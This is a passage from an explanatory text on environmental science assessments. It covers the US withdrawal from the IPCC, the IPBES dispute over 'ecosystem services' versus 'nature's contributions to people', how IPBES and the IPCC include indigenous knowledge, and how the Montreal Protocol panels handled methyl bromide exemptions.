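The United States sent no delegation to the IPCC's Hangzhou session in February 2025, and Katherine Calvin, the NASA chief scientist who co-chaired the mitigation group, did not attend. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the government to withdraw as soon as possible from dozens of international bodies, including the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), describes membership of all these bodies as contrary to American interests. Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, said the step could "only harm the US economy,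 jobs and living standards", according to IISD's *US withdraws from 65 international organizations, UN agencies*.

American scientists can still write for the IPCC through observer organisations, and an alliance of American universities began nominating them in 2025. The government's absence will mainly affect approval sessions, where its delegates made 9 per cent of the recorded interventions in the sixth assessment. The effect on the text is hard to predict. American delegates worked to remove the burning embers chart in 2007, but in 2023 they wanted to keep the bracket that named carbon dioxide and methane. Their departure removes opposition to including some harms and support for including others, and it leaves the countries that want income-based groups without their largest supporter.

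### The outlook that had no summary

Governments failed to approve a summary for policymakers for the seventh edition of the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook*. The report covers climate, biodiversity, land and pollution, and 287 scientists from 82 countries worked on it. Governments met in Nairobi at the end of October 2025 to approve the summary, as they had for the sixth edition in 2019, but they could not agree on issues including fossil fuels, plastics and the amount of meat people eat.

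Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment and had earlier chaired the IPCC and IPBES, told the BBC that a small number of countries had "hijacked" the process. He said the United States had stayed away from the meeting and joined by teleconference at the very end to say it could not agree with most of the report. Press accounts also named Saudi Arabia and Russia among the objectors. As a co-chair, Watson was giving one side's account. Governments that object to advice on diets or subsidies can argue that such matters are for parliaments to decide.

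UNEP published the full report on 9 December 2025 without an approved summary. The scientists kept every passage on fossil fuels, plastics and food that delegates had disputed, which is close to what Stavins had wanted for his chapter. Ministers at the UN Environment Assembly, meeting in Nairobi that week, had the findings but no text that their governments had agreed to.

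## Ecosystem services or nature's contributions: a dispute over categories in IPBES

In 2018, scientists who assess biodiversity argued in journals over what IPBES reports should call the category covering what nature does for people. One group wanted IPBES to keep using "ecosystem services", the term in its own name. The other had already persuaded it to adopt "nature's contributions to people". In climate assessments, by contrast, governments argue over the wording of summaries after scientists have drafted them.

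### What each term covers

In the 1970s, researchers began describing the benefits of ecosystems as services. The idea spread widely through the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed review published in 2005, which sorted services into four types: provisioning (such as food), regulating (such as flood control), cultural (such as recreation) and supporting (such as nutrient cycling). Robert Watson, who chaired that review and later IPBES, has said that ecologists deliberately chose economic language to reach politicians. Because a service is by definition a benefit, researchers who study damage done by nature call it a "disservice".

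IPBES at first used the phrase "nature's benefits to people". In *Update on the classification of nature's contributions to people* (2017), its expert panel explains that "contributions" replaced "benefits" in October 2016 because "benefits" wrongly implied that the category left out nature's harmful effects, and because the word meant different things in different languages and in economics. "Contributions" covers both good and bad effects of living nature on people's quality of life. For example, the same shepherds may value wolves for keeping deer numbers down and resent them for killing sheep.

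The panel listed 18 categories in three overlapping groups. Food, for instance, is mainly a material contribution, but it is also part of people's identity.

| Group | Categories | Harms among IPBES's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating | Habitats; pollination and seed dispersal; air quality; climate; ocean acidity; water flows; water quality; soils; natural hazards; organisms harmful to people | Methane from wetlands; floods downstream; spread of predators, pests and disease carriers; termite damage to buildings |
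| Material | Energy; food and animal feed; materials, pets and working animals; medicines and genes | None |
| Non-material | Learning and inspiration; physical and psychological experiences; support for identities | None |
| All three | Keeping options open for the future | Germs and weeds that evolve resistance to treatment |

The definition treats good and bad effects alike, but the list of categories does not quite do so. Most of the harms are in the regulating group, and no category is reserved for illness or death. A malaria death is counted indirectly, through a change in the number of mosquitoes.

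### One forest in three accounts

*Assessing nature's contributions to people* (Díaz, Pascual and colleagues, 2018) places the 18 categories within what it calls the generalizing perspective. Natural scientists and economists usually take this perspective. They look for one set of categories that applies everywhere and treat people and nature as separate, with benefits and harms flowing from nature to people.

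The context-specific perspective is typical of indigenous and local knowledge. People who take it do not try to extend what they know beyond their own place and culture. They may group nature's contributions around an activity such as fishing, or around a sacred tree or animal, and may see other living things as relatives to whom they owe duties. In an earlier manuscript, *An inclusive approach to assess nature's contributions to people*, Díaz and colleagues compared the generalizing perspective to a zoom lens and the context-specific perspective to a kaleidoscope, which shows a different picture each time the viewer turns it.

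In an invented example, a company wants to clear a forest for a mine that would earn $120 million. Clearing it would release 550,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the trees and soil. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that each tonne does $190 of damage, so the damage would be about $105 million. Mosquitoes in the forest give villagers malaria, and clearing it would end the infections. The villagers also bury their dead there and believe that their ancestors live among the trees.

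| Effect of clearing the forest | Ecosystem services | The 18 categories | Context-specific account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon escapes | Loss of about $105 million | Loss, under climate | May not appear |
| Malaria infections end | Outside the definition, unless the analyst adds disservices | Gain, under harmful organisms | May appear in customs about the forest, not as a separate item |
| The ancestors lose their home | Loss of a cultural service, often without a figure | Loss, under support for identities | The main subject: a broken duty to relatives |

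An analyst who counts only the effects that have a price will compare $105 million with $120 million and recommend the mine, leaving out malaria and the villagers' ancestors. The 18 categories include both, but fewer malaria infections strengthen the case for the mine, and the categories provide no way to weigh that benefit against the loss of a burial ground. Pricing the infections would reopen the 1995 argument over the value of a life. The villagers' account focuses on the burial ground, but a government that read nothing else would not learn about the carbon emissions, which harm people far from the forest.

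A careful study of ecosystem services would also list the burial ground, so in 2018 many defenders of the older term blamed the analyst rather than the category for leaving it out.

### The exchange of 2018

Díaz and her 29 co-authors, Watson among them, accepted in *Science* that the Millennium Assessment had defined ecosystem services broadly, but they criticized the research that followed. In their account, researchers had used ecology to measure the supply of services and economics to estimate their monetary value. Social scientists and indigenous peoples found that the field made little use of their knowledge and stayed away, which narrowed it further. Some came to oppose it because they feared that pricing nature would turn it into a commodity. The group wrote that the need to be inclusive had "required" IPBES to change terms, and that the new approach should produce findings that governments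 were more likely to use.

Leon Braat, editor-in-chief of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, rejected nearly all of this. In *Five reasons why the Science publication…* (2018), he explained why his journal would have turned the paper down. He wrote that more than half of the roughly 650 papers the journal had published since 2012 dealt with social aspects, and that dozens covered cultural services. He argued that the split into positive and negative contributions was the old distinction between services and disservices, and that "nature's contributions to people" had long been a plain-language term for "ecosystem services". He found no evidence for the claim about policy and advised readers to "quickly forget" the article.

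Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti (2018), in *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values*, made a milder case from European experience. They pointed to a 37-partner research project led by social scientists, and to cities where planners worked with local people to map what they valued. They thought the new term might help with audiences who associated the old one with "western science". They agreed with Díaz and colleagues that ecosystem assessments had not taken up enough indigenous knowledge. Braat conceded something similar, since he could cite only a "small but increasing number" of papers on the subject. On this point the critics' evidence supports the change of term, or at least the reason for it.

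The case is harder to judge for the social sciences as a whole. Kai Chan, one of the 30 co-authors, wrote on his laboratory's blog, CHANS Lab Views, that the term "ecosystem services" had put off many excellent social scholars. His own review found that most research on ecosystem services was still simplistic, including its monetary valuations. Braat's count and Chan's review could both be right, because a researcher can interview villagers and still express the results in dollars.

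Rudolf de Groot, a Dutch environmental scientist, and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science* that the two terms were synonyms and that having both would confuse policymakers. The Ecosystem Services Partnership, the network de Groot chairs, quotes the letter on its website. In *There is more to Nature's Contributions to People than Ecosystem Services* (2018), Díaz and her co-authors answered that ecosystem services were a subset of nature's contributions. Chan added that there was "no battle for territory" and that researchers should use whichever term suited their audience. This was softer in tone than the original paper, which had used the phrase "paradigm shift".

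In *IPBES* (2018), Jasper Kenter, an environmental researcher at the University of York, criticised the new term from the other direction. He shared the aim of including more kinds of value but called the change a rebranding. "Contributions", like "services", go only from nature to people. Neither word covers what people do for nature, such as the herding and coppicing that many species depend on, or a duty owed to a forest. The obvious next step for an analyst with a list of contributions is to look for the policy that gives the best total, which is still the economists' method.

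Kenter thought "service" was the better word in one respect, because it implies that somebody wants the thing. By contrast, a company could fence off a rainforest and claim that it was securing nature's contributions without ever asking the people living there. He proposed organising assessments around people's values, grouped by whether people live from nature, in it or with it, and keeping ecosystem services as one idea among several. His objection to the one-way flow is strong for the 18 categories, and IPBES's own classification paper had conceded that they mostly describe such flows. It applies less to the context-specific perspective, which the term "nature's contributions" also covers. He also called the change an outcome of politics rather than of rigorous thinking, but Díaz and colleagues had openly given political legitimacy as one of their reasons.

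*Welcoming different perspectives in IPBES* (2018), by Garry Peterson and eight colleagues, argued for keeping both terms. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A breeze of perspectives in a stormy debate* (2018), they credited the new framework with taking culture more seriously and warned that a feud could weaken support for IPBES. They also noticed a problem that the others had mostly missed. The new category's creators had widened it to include spirits and mosquitoes, but some readers might think it excluded farms. Few people think of a city or a wheat field as "nature", yet most of the world's population lives in or depends on such places, and "ecosystem" had clearly included them.

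### Who had been left out

The dispute also concerned who ran IPBES. In August 2018 Ehsan Masood reported in *Nature* (reprinted in *Scientific American* as *The Battle for the Soul of Biodiversity*) that some prominent economists and ecologists felt sidelined. Pavan Sukhdev, an economist who led a UN study on the economics of biodiversity, said the controversy had left him "bewildered". De Groot said members of his network of about 3,000 scientists believed that IPBES was banning their approach.

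Their main example was the 2016 report on pollinators, which estimated that crops worth up to $577 billion a year relied on animal pollination. Sukhdev and others wanted the summary to give such figures more prominence. De Groot argued that money gets the attention of governments that would ignore an appeal to nature's contributions. IPBES's leaders replied that this would favour one branch of economics over every other discipline. Sebsebe Demissew, an Ethiopian botanist and former member of the expert panel, said that in many cultures pricing a forest was like asking a person "what price, your limb?"

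Díaz denied that there was any ban. Watson responded to a narrower complaint, that nobody had invited de Groot's network to a June meeting in Bonn where IPBES discussed the new approach. He said the meeting was for member governments, and that the 49 of 129 that came had supported the change. His reply answers the charge of discrimination better than the charge of exclusion, since Masood describes IPBES scientists as taking part. The critics could still publish freely and work on IPBES reports, but they had lost control of the headline term, which matters because those reports influence what governments fund and measure.

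The public dispute soon eased. After the article appeared, de Groot, Sukhdev and Mark Gough of the Natural Capital Coalition wrote in a joint letter that the community was "undivided" on people's dependence on nature, whatever the terminology (reported in Ecosystem Services Partnership, 2018).

### The 2022 values assessment

IPBES dealt with the underlying question in a report on how people value nature, whose summary governments approved in Bonn in July 2022. Unai Pascual, a co-author of the *Science* paper, was one of the report's leaders. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, did not choose between the terms. They set out a typology of values, in which three kinds of specific value do most of the work:

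- Instrumental values treat nature as a means to an end, and the authors associate "ecosystem services" with these.
- Relational values lie in people's ties with nature and, through it, with each other, such as care or a sense of place.
- Intrinsic values belong to a species or habitat whether or not anyone benefits from it.

They also grouped the ways people relate to nature into living from, with, in and as nature. The first three match Kenter's proposal. The fourth, living as nature, covers people who, for example, regard a river as family.

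IPBES found about 79,000 valuation studies and examined 1,163 from 2010 to 2020 in depth. It reported that 74 per cent of the studies focused on instrumental values, 20 per cent on intrinsic values and 6 per cent on relational values. Only 1 per cent involved affected people at every step. The focus on instrumental values supports the claim that research had stayed narrow, though the sample covers all valuation of nature, not only work on ecosystem services, and Pascual had been on one side of the argument.

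Fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies report that a policy decision used them. The true rate is probably higher, because researchers often publish before governments decide. Still, the figure gives neither side much support. De Groot argued that economic values get through to governments, yet few of these studies reported being used, though most dealt with instrumental values. Díaz and colleagues had promised findings that governments would be more likely to use, but the assessment does not test whether the new category does better.

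Pascual and colleagues also addressed the problem of the sacred forest by sorting values into three groups. Some values share a unit and can be compared directly. Others have different units but can be shown side by side, for example as layers on a map. The third group is incommensurable, as when a development project brings jobs but destroys sacred sites. They wrote that nobody can rank such values or compensate for the loss of one with another, but that decision-makers can consider them in parallel, for instance by deliberating with the people affected. This resembles the logic of the burning embers chart, with discussion instead of coloured bars. Fewer than 1 per cent of the studies had taken this approach, so the advice for the hardest cases is based on very little practice.

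### The terms since then

IPBES never dropped the older term, "ecosystem services". Its 2019 global assessment is on "biodiversity and ecosystem services", while the chapter by Brauman, Garibaldi and Polasky (2019), in *Status and Trends*, is on nature's contributions to people. In 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments used both terms in a single set of decisions, approving the scoping of a second global assessment of "ecosystem services" and commissioning a report on monitoring "nature's contributions to people".

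More recent reports favour the newer phrase. In the summary of the December 2024 assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food, health and climate, IPBES says it focuses on "biodiversity and on nature's contributions to people". The full title of the February 2026 business assessment also includes the phrase (IPBES, 2026). Austria's environment ministry uses both terms in its public description of that report (BMLUK, 2026).

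Stephen Polasky, an economist who co-wrote the 2018 *Science* paper, co-chaired the business assessment. He told the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) that companies often seem to make more money by degrading biodiversity than by protecting it, a point that can be made in either vocabulary. National statisticians have less choice, because the international standard for ecosystem accounting uses the category of ecosystem services and values nature at market-equivalent prices. A government that wants nature in its economic accounts will therefore record the carbon in a forest under ecosystem services, and will have to record the forest's ancestral significance elsewhere.

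## Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES reports

IPBES authors can record the loss of a sacred forest under the category of nature's contributions to people. They still need evidence that people regard the forest as sacred and are losing it, and those who could provide that evidence seldom publish in journals. These people may keep their knowledge in stories, songs, rituals or ways of farming. IPBES has developed a procedure for collecting such knowledge, while the IPCC has mostly left this to individual author teams.

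### From a workshop to a chapter

IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge*, which governments approved in Bonn in March 2017, defines this knowledge broadly, as the knowledge, practices and beliefs that communities hold about how living beings, including people, relate to one another and to their environments. It distinguishes community members who hold such knowledge from "experts on indigenous and local knowledge", who may be outsiders, such as anthropologists. Both can sit on an author team, so a chapter may have several experts on indigenous peoples and no indigenous author.

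A standing task force supports the authors. Peter Bates of IPBES described the current practice at a February workshop, in slides published by the IPCC (2026). Ten of the task force's 14 members are indigenous, and UNESCO hosts its staff. A full assessment has four "dialogue workshops", where authors meet indigenous and community representatives. The first takes place online before the assessment starts and helps frame its questions. At the second, participants choose the themes that matter to them. They review the first drafts at the third, and the second drafts and the summary for policymakers at the fourth. Fast-track assessments have only two workshops.

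IPBES authors who work on Indigenous and local knowledge form a liaison group and search journals, community reports, videos, art and poetry. IPBES also issues an online call for contributions, and people can send posters or audio recordings as well as manuscripts.

Authors cannot cite a conversation, so IPBES also writes up each workshop, lets participants correct the text and then publishes it as a citable document. IPBES's *Report of the first Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2025), for an assessment of biodiversity monitoring, includes the consent document and a list of participants as annexes.

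Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, IPBES should tell people how it will use their knowledge before they share it, and accept a refusal. In the 2017 text, IPBES promises to seek consent only "as appropriate". *Considerations When Working with Indigenous and Local Knowledge* (2022), an IPBES guideline for authors, is more specific. Workshop participants may withdraw what they contributed at any time. Authors who want to highlight a case study from a workshop report should ask the participants to approve the passage. Authors should also watch for published material that describes rituals or medicines, or that criticises communities, and can ask the task force or workshop participants to check it. They might then, for example, summarise how a community uses medicinal plants without giving the details.

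Communities do not have final consent over an assessment's findings. IPBES applies the same rule to every owner of data, because the findings are supposed to come from a review of the evidence. The rule is defensible, since companies with a stake in the findings, such as fishing companies, would also use a veto if they had one. But a villager who sends in a text must accept that the authors may rewrite it or leave it out. When authors rely on published studies, they usually cannot find out whether the original researchers asked anyone's permission.

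### The pollination and global assessments

IPBES finished its first assessment, on pollinators and food production, in 2016, a year before governments approved the procedure for working with indigenous and local knowledge. The assessment had one dialogue workshop, no liaison group and no call for contributions. Even so, community knowledge widened the list of losses in the summary for policymakers, which covered pollinators' role in heritage, identity and social relations as well as the crop values that economists favoured.

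In a hypothetical valley, disease kills the wild stingless bees, and farmers bring in European honeybees. Harvests recover fully, so an account based on crops shows no lasting loss. But the families who kept stingless bees have lost the honey they used as medicine and the ceremonies that went with collecting it.

SwedBio, a biodiversity programme at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, later held a dialogue about the findings with indigenous people who had contributed to the assessment. They thought some of the key messages could support their claims to territory and help win recognition for practices such as the rotational farming of Hin Lad Nai, a village in northern Thailand, where people crop a plot for a short time and then leave it to regrow. A table of crop values can show the effect of losing bees, but not a community's loss of the land where it looks after them. The knowledge holders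 had taken no part in writing the summary, and those in the dialogue concluded that its messages would have been different if they had.

In a 2020 journal article, Pamela McElwee and other contributors to the 2019 IPBES global assessment called it the first global-scale assessment to engage systematically with indigenous and local knowledge. Its summary for policymakers reported that nature was generally declining more slowly on indigenous peoples' lands than elsewhere, and that 72 per cent of the indicators developed by indigenous peoples and local communities showed continuing deterioration. The second finding depends on what the communities chose to monitor. Herders might track the one grass their animals prefer, for example, where an ecologist might track total plant cover. The percentage gives each indicator equal weight, so it shows how common the deterioration is but not how severe.

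The task force later measured how its methods had changed. Athayde, Cariño and colleagues (2023), in *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES functions*, counted the sentences in each summary that specifically discussed communities or their knowledge. The last column here divides their counts by the length of the summary:

| Assessment | Dialogue workshops | Liaison group and call for contributions | Sentences in summary | Sentences per 1,000 words |
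|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollination (2016) | 1 | No | 28 | 2.2 |
| Land degradation (2018) | 0 | No | 25 | 1.5 |
| Global (2019) | 1 | Yes | 70 | 2.9 |
| Sustainable use of wild species (2022) | 3 | Yes | 105 | 5.5 |
| Values of nature (2022) | 3 | Yes | 70 | 3.9 |

The sentence count rose from 28 to 70 between the pollination and global assessments, but the global summary was nearly twice as long, so the rate rose by only about a third. The larger increases came with the three-workshop cycle. Subject matter probably explains part of this, because a report on hunting, fishing and gathering has to discuss the people who do them. A sentence count also can't show whether community knowledge produced a finding or whether communities are merely mentioned in it.

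Athayde and colleagues also surveyed 18 authors who worked on the global assessment and the two 2022 reports, and 16 community members who had taken part in IPBES work. Both groups thought the dialogue workshops were effective. But authors complained that too few people in each chapter team worked on this knowledge, so the teams did not always process submissions to the call efficiently or use them systematically. Community members often could not tell what had happened to their contributions. The surveys were small, all the respondents were participants, and the task force was reviewing its own work, so the results call for caution, especially the praise.

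### When the hunters and the traps disagree

An author who has a honey hunter's account still has to decide how much to trust it. Athayde and colleagues report that authors who work with community knowledge often have to justify their methods to the rest of the chapter team. The team has some good reasons to ask. A reader on another continent cannot question the hunter, memories change over time, and a community in a land dispute has an interest in the answer, just as a company would. Scientists submit their own work to outside checks, and a panel that exempted one kind of source from those checks would find it hard to explain its confidence levels to governments. On this view, the hunter's account is a lead that authors can rely on once a survey confirms it.

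The main alternative to requiring scientific confirmation is the "multiple evidence base", which Maria Tengö of the Stockholm Resilience Centre and colleagues developed alongside IPBES. They oppose using one system of knowledge to validate another. Communities have their own ways of checking claims. For instance, hunters compare what they have seen, and someone who relies on a wrong claim about where bees nest wastes a day's walk. Requiring scientific confirmation would also prevent a panel from learning anything that scientists did not already know.

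*Weaving knowledge systems in IPBES, CBD and beyond* (Tengö, Hill and colleagues, 2017) sets out five tasks for bringing knowledge systems together. People first mobilise knowledge (put it into a form they can share) and translate it so that each side understands the other. They then negotiate where the accounts agree and differ, synthesise them into a picture that everyone finds useful, and apply the result. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2017) compares this to weaving, where each thread stays intact within the cloth.

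IPBES has adopted parts of both positions. Its 2017 approach calls for "validation through the indigenous and local knowledge system from which it comes" and instructs authors to use the panel's ordinary confidence levels when they synthesise the material. These instructions can conflict. If every elder in one valley agrees that bees have declined, the finding is well established there but is only a single case in a global assessment.

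Suppose, in another invented case, that traps at ten sites in the valley have caught about the same number of bees each year for five years, but the honey hunters say they now find three nests on a walk where they used to find twelve. An author following Tengö and colleagues would first check whether the two accounts describe the same thing. The hunters may be counting only the species that make honey, while the traps catch every kind of bee. Or they may be comparing today with thirty years ago, before anyone set a trap. If either explanation holds, the accounts do not conflict, and the author can report that total numbers have recently been stable after a long fall in the honey-making species.

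If the disagreement remains, the author can take it to a dialogue workshop. The chapter should then present both accounts with the basis for each, and should not average them or reject the hunters' account because it conflicts with the trap data. The 2017 approach similarly calls for describing the "different understandings" that come from different ways of knowing. SwedBio argues that a synthesis that ignores differences to reach consensus is likely to reinforce power inequalities, and that contradictions often reveal gaps worth researching.

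Colleagues who want scientific checks would take most of the same steps, but at the end they would treat the decline the hunters reported as unconfirmed and give it low confidence. If the hunters are right, the bees may be gone before a survey crew arrives. Printing both accounts also has a drawback, because it leaves a ministry to decide whether to restrict a pesticide without knowing which account is more likely.

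The multiple evidence base approach is most persuasive on which losses matter. A family is the obvious authority on what the end of a honey ceremony means to them, which insect traps cannot measure. The case for scientific checks is stronger on physical facts, such as how many nests remain, especially when a government will act on the answer. Many claims mix the two, and authors then have to separate them sentence by sentence.

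### Complaints from inside IPBES

Many of the sharpest criticisms come from people who have written IPBES reports. Turnhout, Bridgewater and colleagues (2026) all contributed to the assessment of transformative change that governments approved in December 2024, and they reflect on it in *Knowing and unknowing transformative change*. IPBES held three dialogues for the assessment, with what they call "mixed results". The dialogue reports were helpful and fed into the review of drafts. But some contributors thought the process did not sufficiently separate land-management techniques from the beliefs behind them, and that IPBES might therefore include indigenous people only as practitioners of traditional livelihoods.

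The consent rules do not prevent a subtle kind of extraction, in which an author takes a community's method of restoring forests, with everyone's consent, but leaves out the community's reasons for restoring them. IPBES's best reply is that its recent reports have tried to include more of this reasoning. In the 2024 assessment of links between biodiversity, water, food and health, workshop participants and contributing authors helped to describe those links in terms that included spirituality, reciprocity and self-determination. The assessment also drew on 87 case studies that reported communities' own observations and indicators.

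Indigenous participation can be token as well. *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026), a briefing from the International Institute for Environment and Development in London, draws on interviews with nine IPCC and IPBES authors. It concludes that indigenous contributors often join too late to affect a chapter's framing. Few indigenous people apply to be IPBES authors in the first place. Athayde and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English and quantitative methods, and to the lack of employers who would pay for the time. IPBES also offers no travel support to experts from the UN's group of Western countries, so a Sámi reindeer herder from Norway has to find other funding, even though the herder may benefit little from Norway's wealth.

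To its credit, the task force itself published most of these complaints, but it cannot resolve them alone. Governments control the budget and nominate most of the experts. According to IIED, many governments do not prioritize nominating or funding indigenous experts.

The published literature is itself biased. Turnhout and colleagues report that in a large body of research on who drives transformative change, about 30 per cent of items referred to business, 12 per cent to local communities and 2.1 per cent to indigenous peoples. IPBES authors can reply that they have to review the research that exists. The call for contributions is supposed to bring in knowledge from outside that research, but it works less well when nobody has time to read the submissions. IPBES also limits its readership by publishing only in English, apart from the summaries for policymakers and a few other products.

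Material that gets into a chapter can still be left out of the summary. *Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments* (Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) calls synthesis arguably the hardest of the five tasks. *How Indigenous Peoples and local communities can have a greater say* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2026) explains that diversity is often lost or hidden when authors condense rich information into key messages. Tengö and colleagues, some of whom are Indigenous, suggest that IPBES use "minority/majority messages", so that a summary could report a dissenting view beside the main one.

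The idea resembles the minority statements that IPBES rules already allow. But governments approve summaries by consensus, so any government criticised in a minority message about land rights would have to agree to it.

### The IPCC's looser practice

In its procedures, the IPCC prefers peer-reviewed work but accepts that reports from governments, industry and other organisations may contain crucial information. It has no equivalent of the IPBES task force or its cycle of workshops. In the preface to an IPCC workshop report (2026), Jim Skea and the panel's vice-chair, Ramón Pichs-Madruga, acknowledge that the IPCC's approach has been "less systematic" than IPBES's.

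Some IPCC teams have done much to include indigenous knowledge without a system for it. For the North America chapter of the 2022 impacts report, indigenous contributing authors from Canada, the United States and Mexico wrote the text on indigenous peoples and their knowledge. They had access to the whole chapter, so their contributions were not confined to one section. Other authors in the same cycle had too few citable sources, so they published a compendium of indigenous and local knowledge outside the IPCC and cited that, much as IPBES authors cite workshop reports. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, an observer that represents Inuit across the Arctic, also sent in review comments and lobbied government delegations. IIED credits it with a key part in getting the IPCC to treat indigenous knowledge and local knowledge as separate things. The distinction matters to indigenous peoples because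 they hold collective rights that a fishing village or a farmers' group may not.

The IPCC held a workshop in Reading, England, in February 2026 to try to catch up on indigenous and local knowledge. The 43 participants included holders of this knowledge, and just over half of the group had never worked with the IPCC. They recommended setting up task groups on both kinds of knowledge, paying indigenous authors, and letting indigenous contributors answer reviewers' comments and approve edits to their text. They also wanted the IPCC to widen its mandate beyond "scientific, economic or technical information".

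The IPCC has not adopted these recommendations. Author teams could act on some of them now, for instance by mapping where indigenous and local knowledge would improve the chapters they are writing. A wider mandate looks a long way off, because it would need the agreement of governments that have failed for nearly two years to settle a timetable. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC has already appointed indigenous lead authors in all three working groups, and IIED reports that indigenous people are serving for the first time as coordinating lead authors, who run chapters.

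IPBES has begun its second global assessment, in which the second chapter will cover different knowledge systems and the role of indigenous peoples and local communities. Bates's slides describe plans for more indigenous authors and leaders, methods from indigenous traditions, and material such as audio recordings, artworks and rituals. Some of the authors and community members in the 2023 surveys asked for a dedicated chapter. Such a chapter should give indigenous authors more control over method, and they may spend less time defending their methods to sceptical colleagues. But authors elsewhere in the report may leave the subject to chapter 2, and the authors IIED interviewed also wanted such knowledge worked into every chapter.

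## The ozone panels: methyl bromide exemptions and a by-product of replacement chemicals

The IPCC and IPBES cannot publish a summary until governments have gone through it line by line. The three panels that serve the Montreal Protocol publish their findings without this step. The treaty's member governments, called the parties, set the panels' questions in advance and leave the answers to the experts. The parties then negotiate over what to do about the answers.

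The arrangement gets some of the credit for a very successful treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty's parties, 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The panels have had more difficulty with methyl bromide, a farm fumigant that growers wanted to keep, and with an acid that forms when some replacement refrigerants break down.

### Who asks, who answers and who signs off

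The parties agree on a list of topics for each panel about three years before its main report is due. For the reports due at the end of 2026, they gave the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) 11 topics, including progress towards substitutes in every industry and the stock of controlled chemicals that remains in storage and equipment (TEAP, 2025). The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) must look at the effects of ultraviolet light and at the chemicals that persist after controlled substances and their substitutes break down.

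The science and technology panels both work on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some factories produce as waste. The technology panel adds up the emissions that countries and factories report, while the science panel calculates them from measurements of the air. The two totals do not match. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties encouraged countries to share atmospheric data and asked the science panel for more analysis. This response is weak because sharing is voluntary, but no delegation had the chance to remove the discrepancy from the panels' findings through negotiation.

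EEAP's *Summary of Progress and emerging issues* (2025) lists the steps for the effects panel's current assessment. Members draft the chapters and an executive summary, and outside experts comment in May and June. The panel revises the text, meets invited reviewers for two days in September, and sends the finished assessment to the secretariat in December. The science panel's authors also settle their own summary, and the co-chairs of all three panels then write a joint synthesis.

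The technology panel relies on committees of about 20 specialists, with one committee for each group of uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties adopted in 2012, requires the panel to forward a committee's report unchanged, apart from corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. The panel may attach comments.

Governments nominate the technology panel's members, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. Members may not currently represent a government or take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. About half should come from developing countries. The panel and its committees admit no observers and do not share their drafts, so outsiders see much less of their reasoning than IPCC reviewers do. Anyone may write to a committee's co-chairs about its report, and the co-chairs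 must answer.

The bargaining is easiest to see in decisions about money. At Kigali the parties had to refill the fund that helps developing countries comply. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported the technology panel's estimate that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The parties settled on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure, and nearly half of that sum was left over from earlier years. In an IPCC approval session, delegates who thought such an estimate too high could have tried to remove it from the summary. The technology panel's estimate stayed in print, so readers can compare it with the amount the parties agreed.

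*Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, called the lower end of an earlier version of the panel's estimate unrealistic because it left out a fund for energy efficiency.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills almost everything living in soil, including worms, fungi and weeds. Growers pump it under plastic sheeting before they plant strawberries or tomatoes, and millers and shippers fumigate buildings and cargo with it. Some of every dose escapes, and when it reaches the stratosphere its bromine destroys ozone. Under the treaty, a tonne of it counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11, the reference chemical. The parties brought methyl bromide under control in 1992 and later set end dates of 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones, with an exemption for "critical uses".

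Under a 1997 decision, a government seeking an exemption must show that losing methyl bromide for a particular use would significantly disrupt a market, and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. It must also show that users are keeping doses and leaks down, that existing stocks won't cover the need, and that someone is working on alternatives.

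Governments sent their requests, known as nominations, to the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee. The committee published interim findings in the spring, such as TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and final ones a few months later, in time for the parties' annual meeting. It could recommend all, some or none of the requested amount, or say it lacked the information to judge. The parties then decided how much to allow, and each government divided its allowance among users. The American rule for 2009, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, has separate allocations for new production and for stocks.

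Very local details could decide a request. In its *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Nomination for Preplant Soil Use for Strawberry Fruit* (2007), the United States asked for 1,336.754 tonnes for the 2009 season. One of the main changes from the previous year was a new estimate of how much land has karst, or fissured limestone. Fumigants can leak through karst into drinking water, and American regulators restrict one of the main alternatives to methyl bromide there, so fewer growers can switch in regions with more karst.

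Suppose a government asks for 300 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat 1,000 hectares at 300 kg per hectare. The committee finds that growers on 400 of the hectares could use another fumigant, and that the rest could use 200 kg per hectare under a less leaky plastic film. It recommends 120 tonnes (600 hectares × 200 kg). Agronomists can check both findings in field trials.

The word "economically" is harder to apply. American cocoa importers, for example, could use phosphine, but the United States argued that fumigating the beans with it takes more than 96 hours, against 24 with methyl bromide, and that the delay costs manufacturers money. The committee had to judge how much extra cost makes an alternative unfeasible, and the 1997 decision gives no figure. Accepting a small loss as sufficient protects growers' and manufacturers' incomes, but it allows more damage to the ozone layer than requiring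 a large loss would, exposing people everywhere to slightly more ultraviolet light. The panels' technical question therefore involves a choice between harms, much as the 1995 damage totals did.

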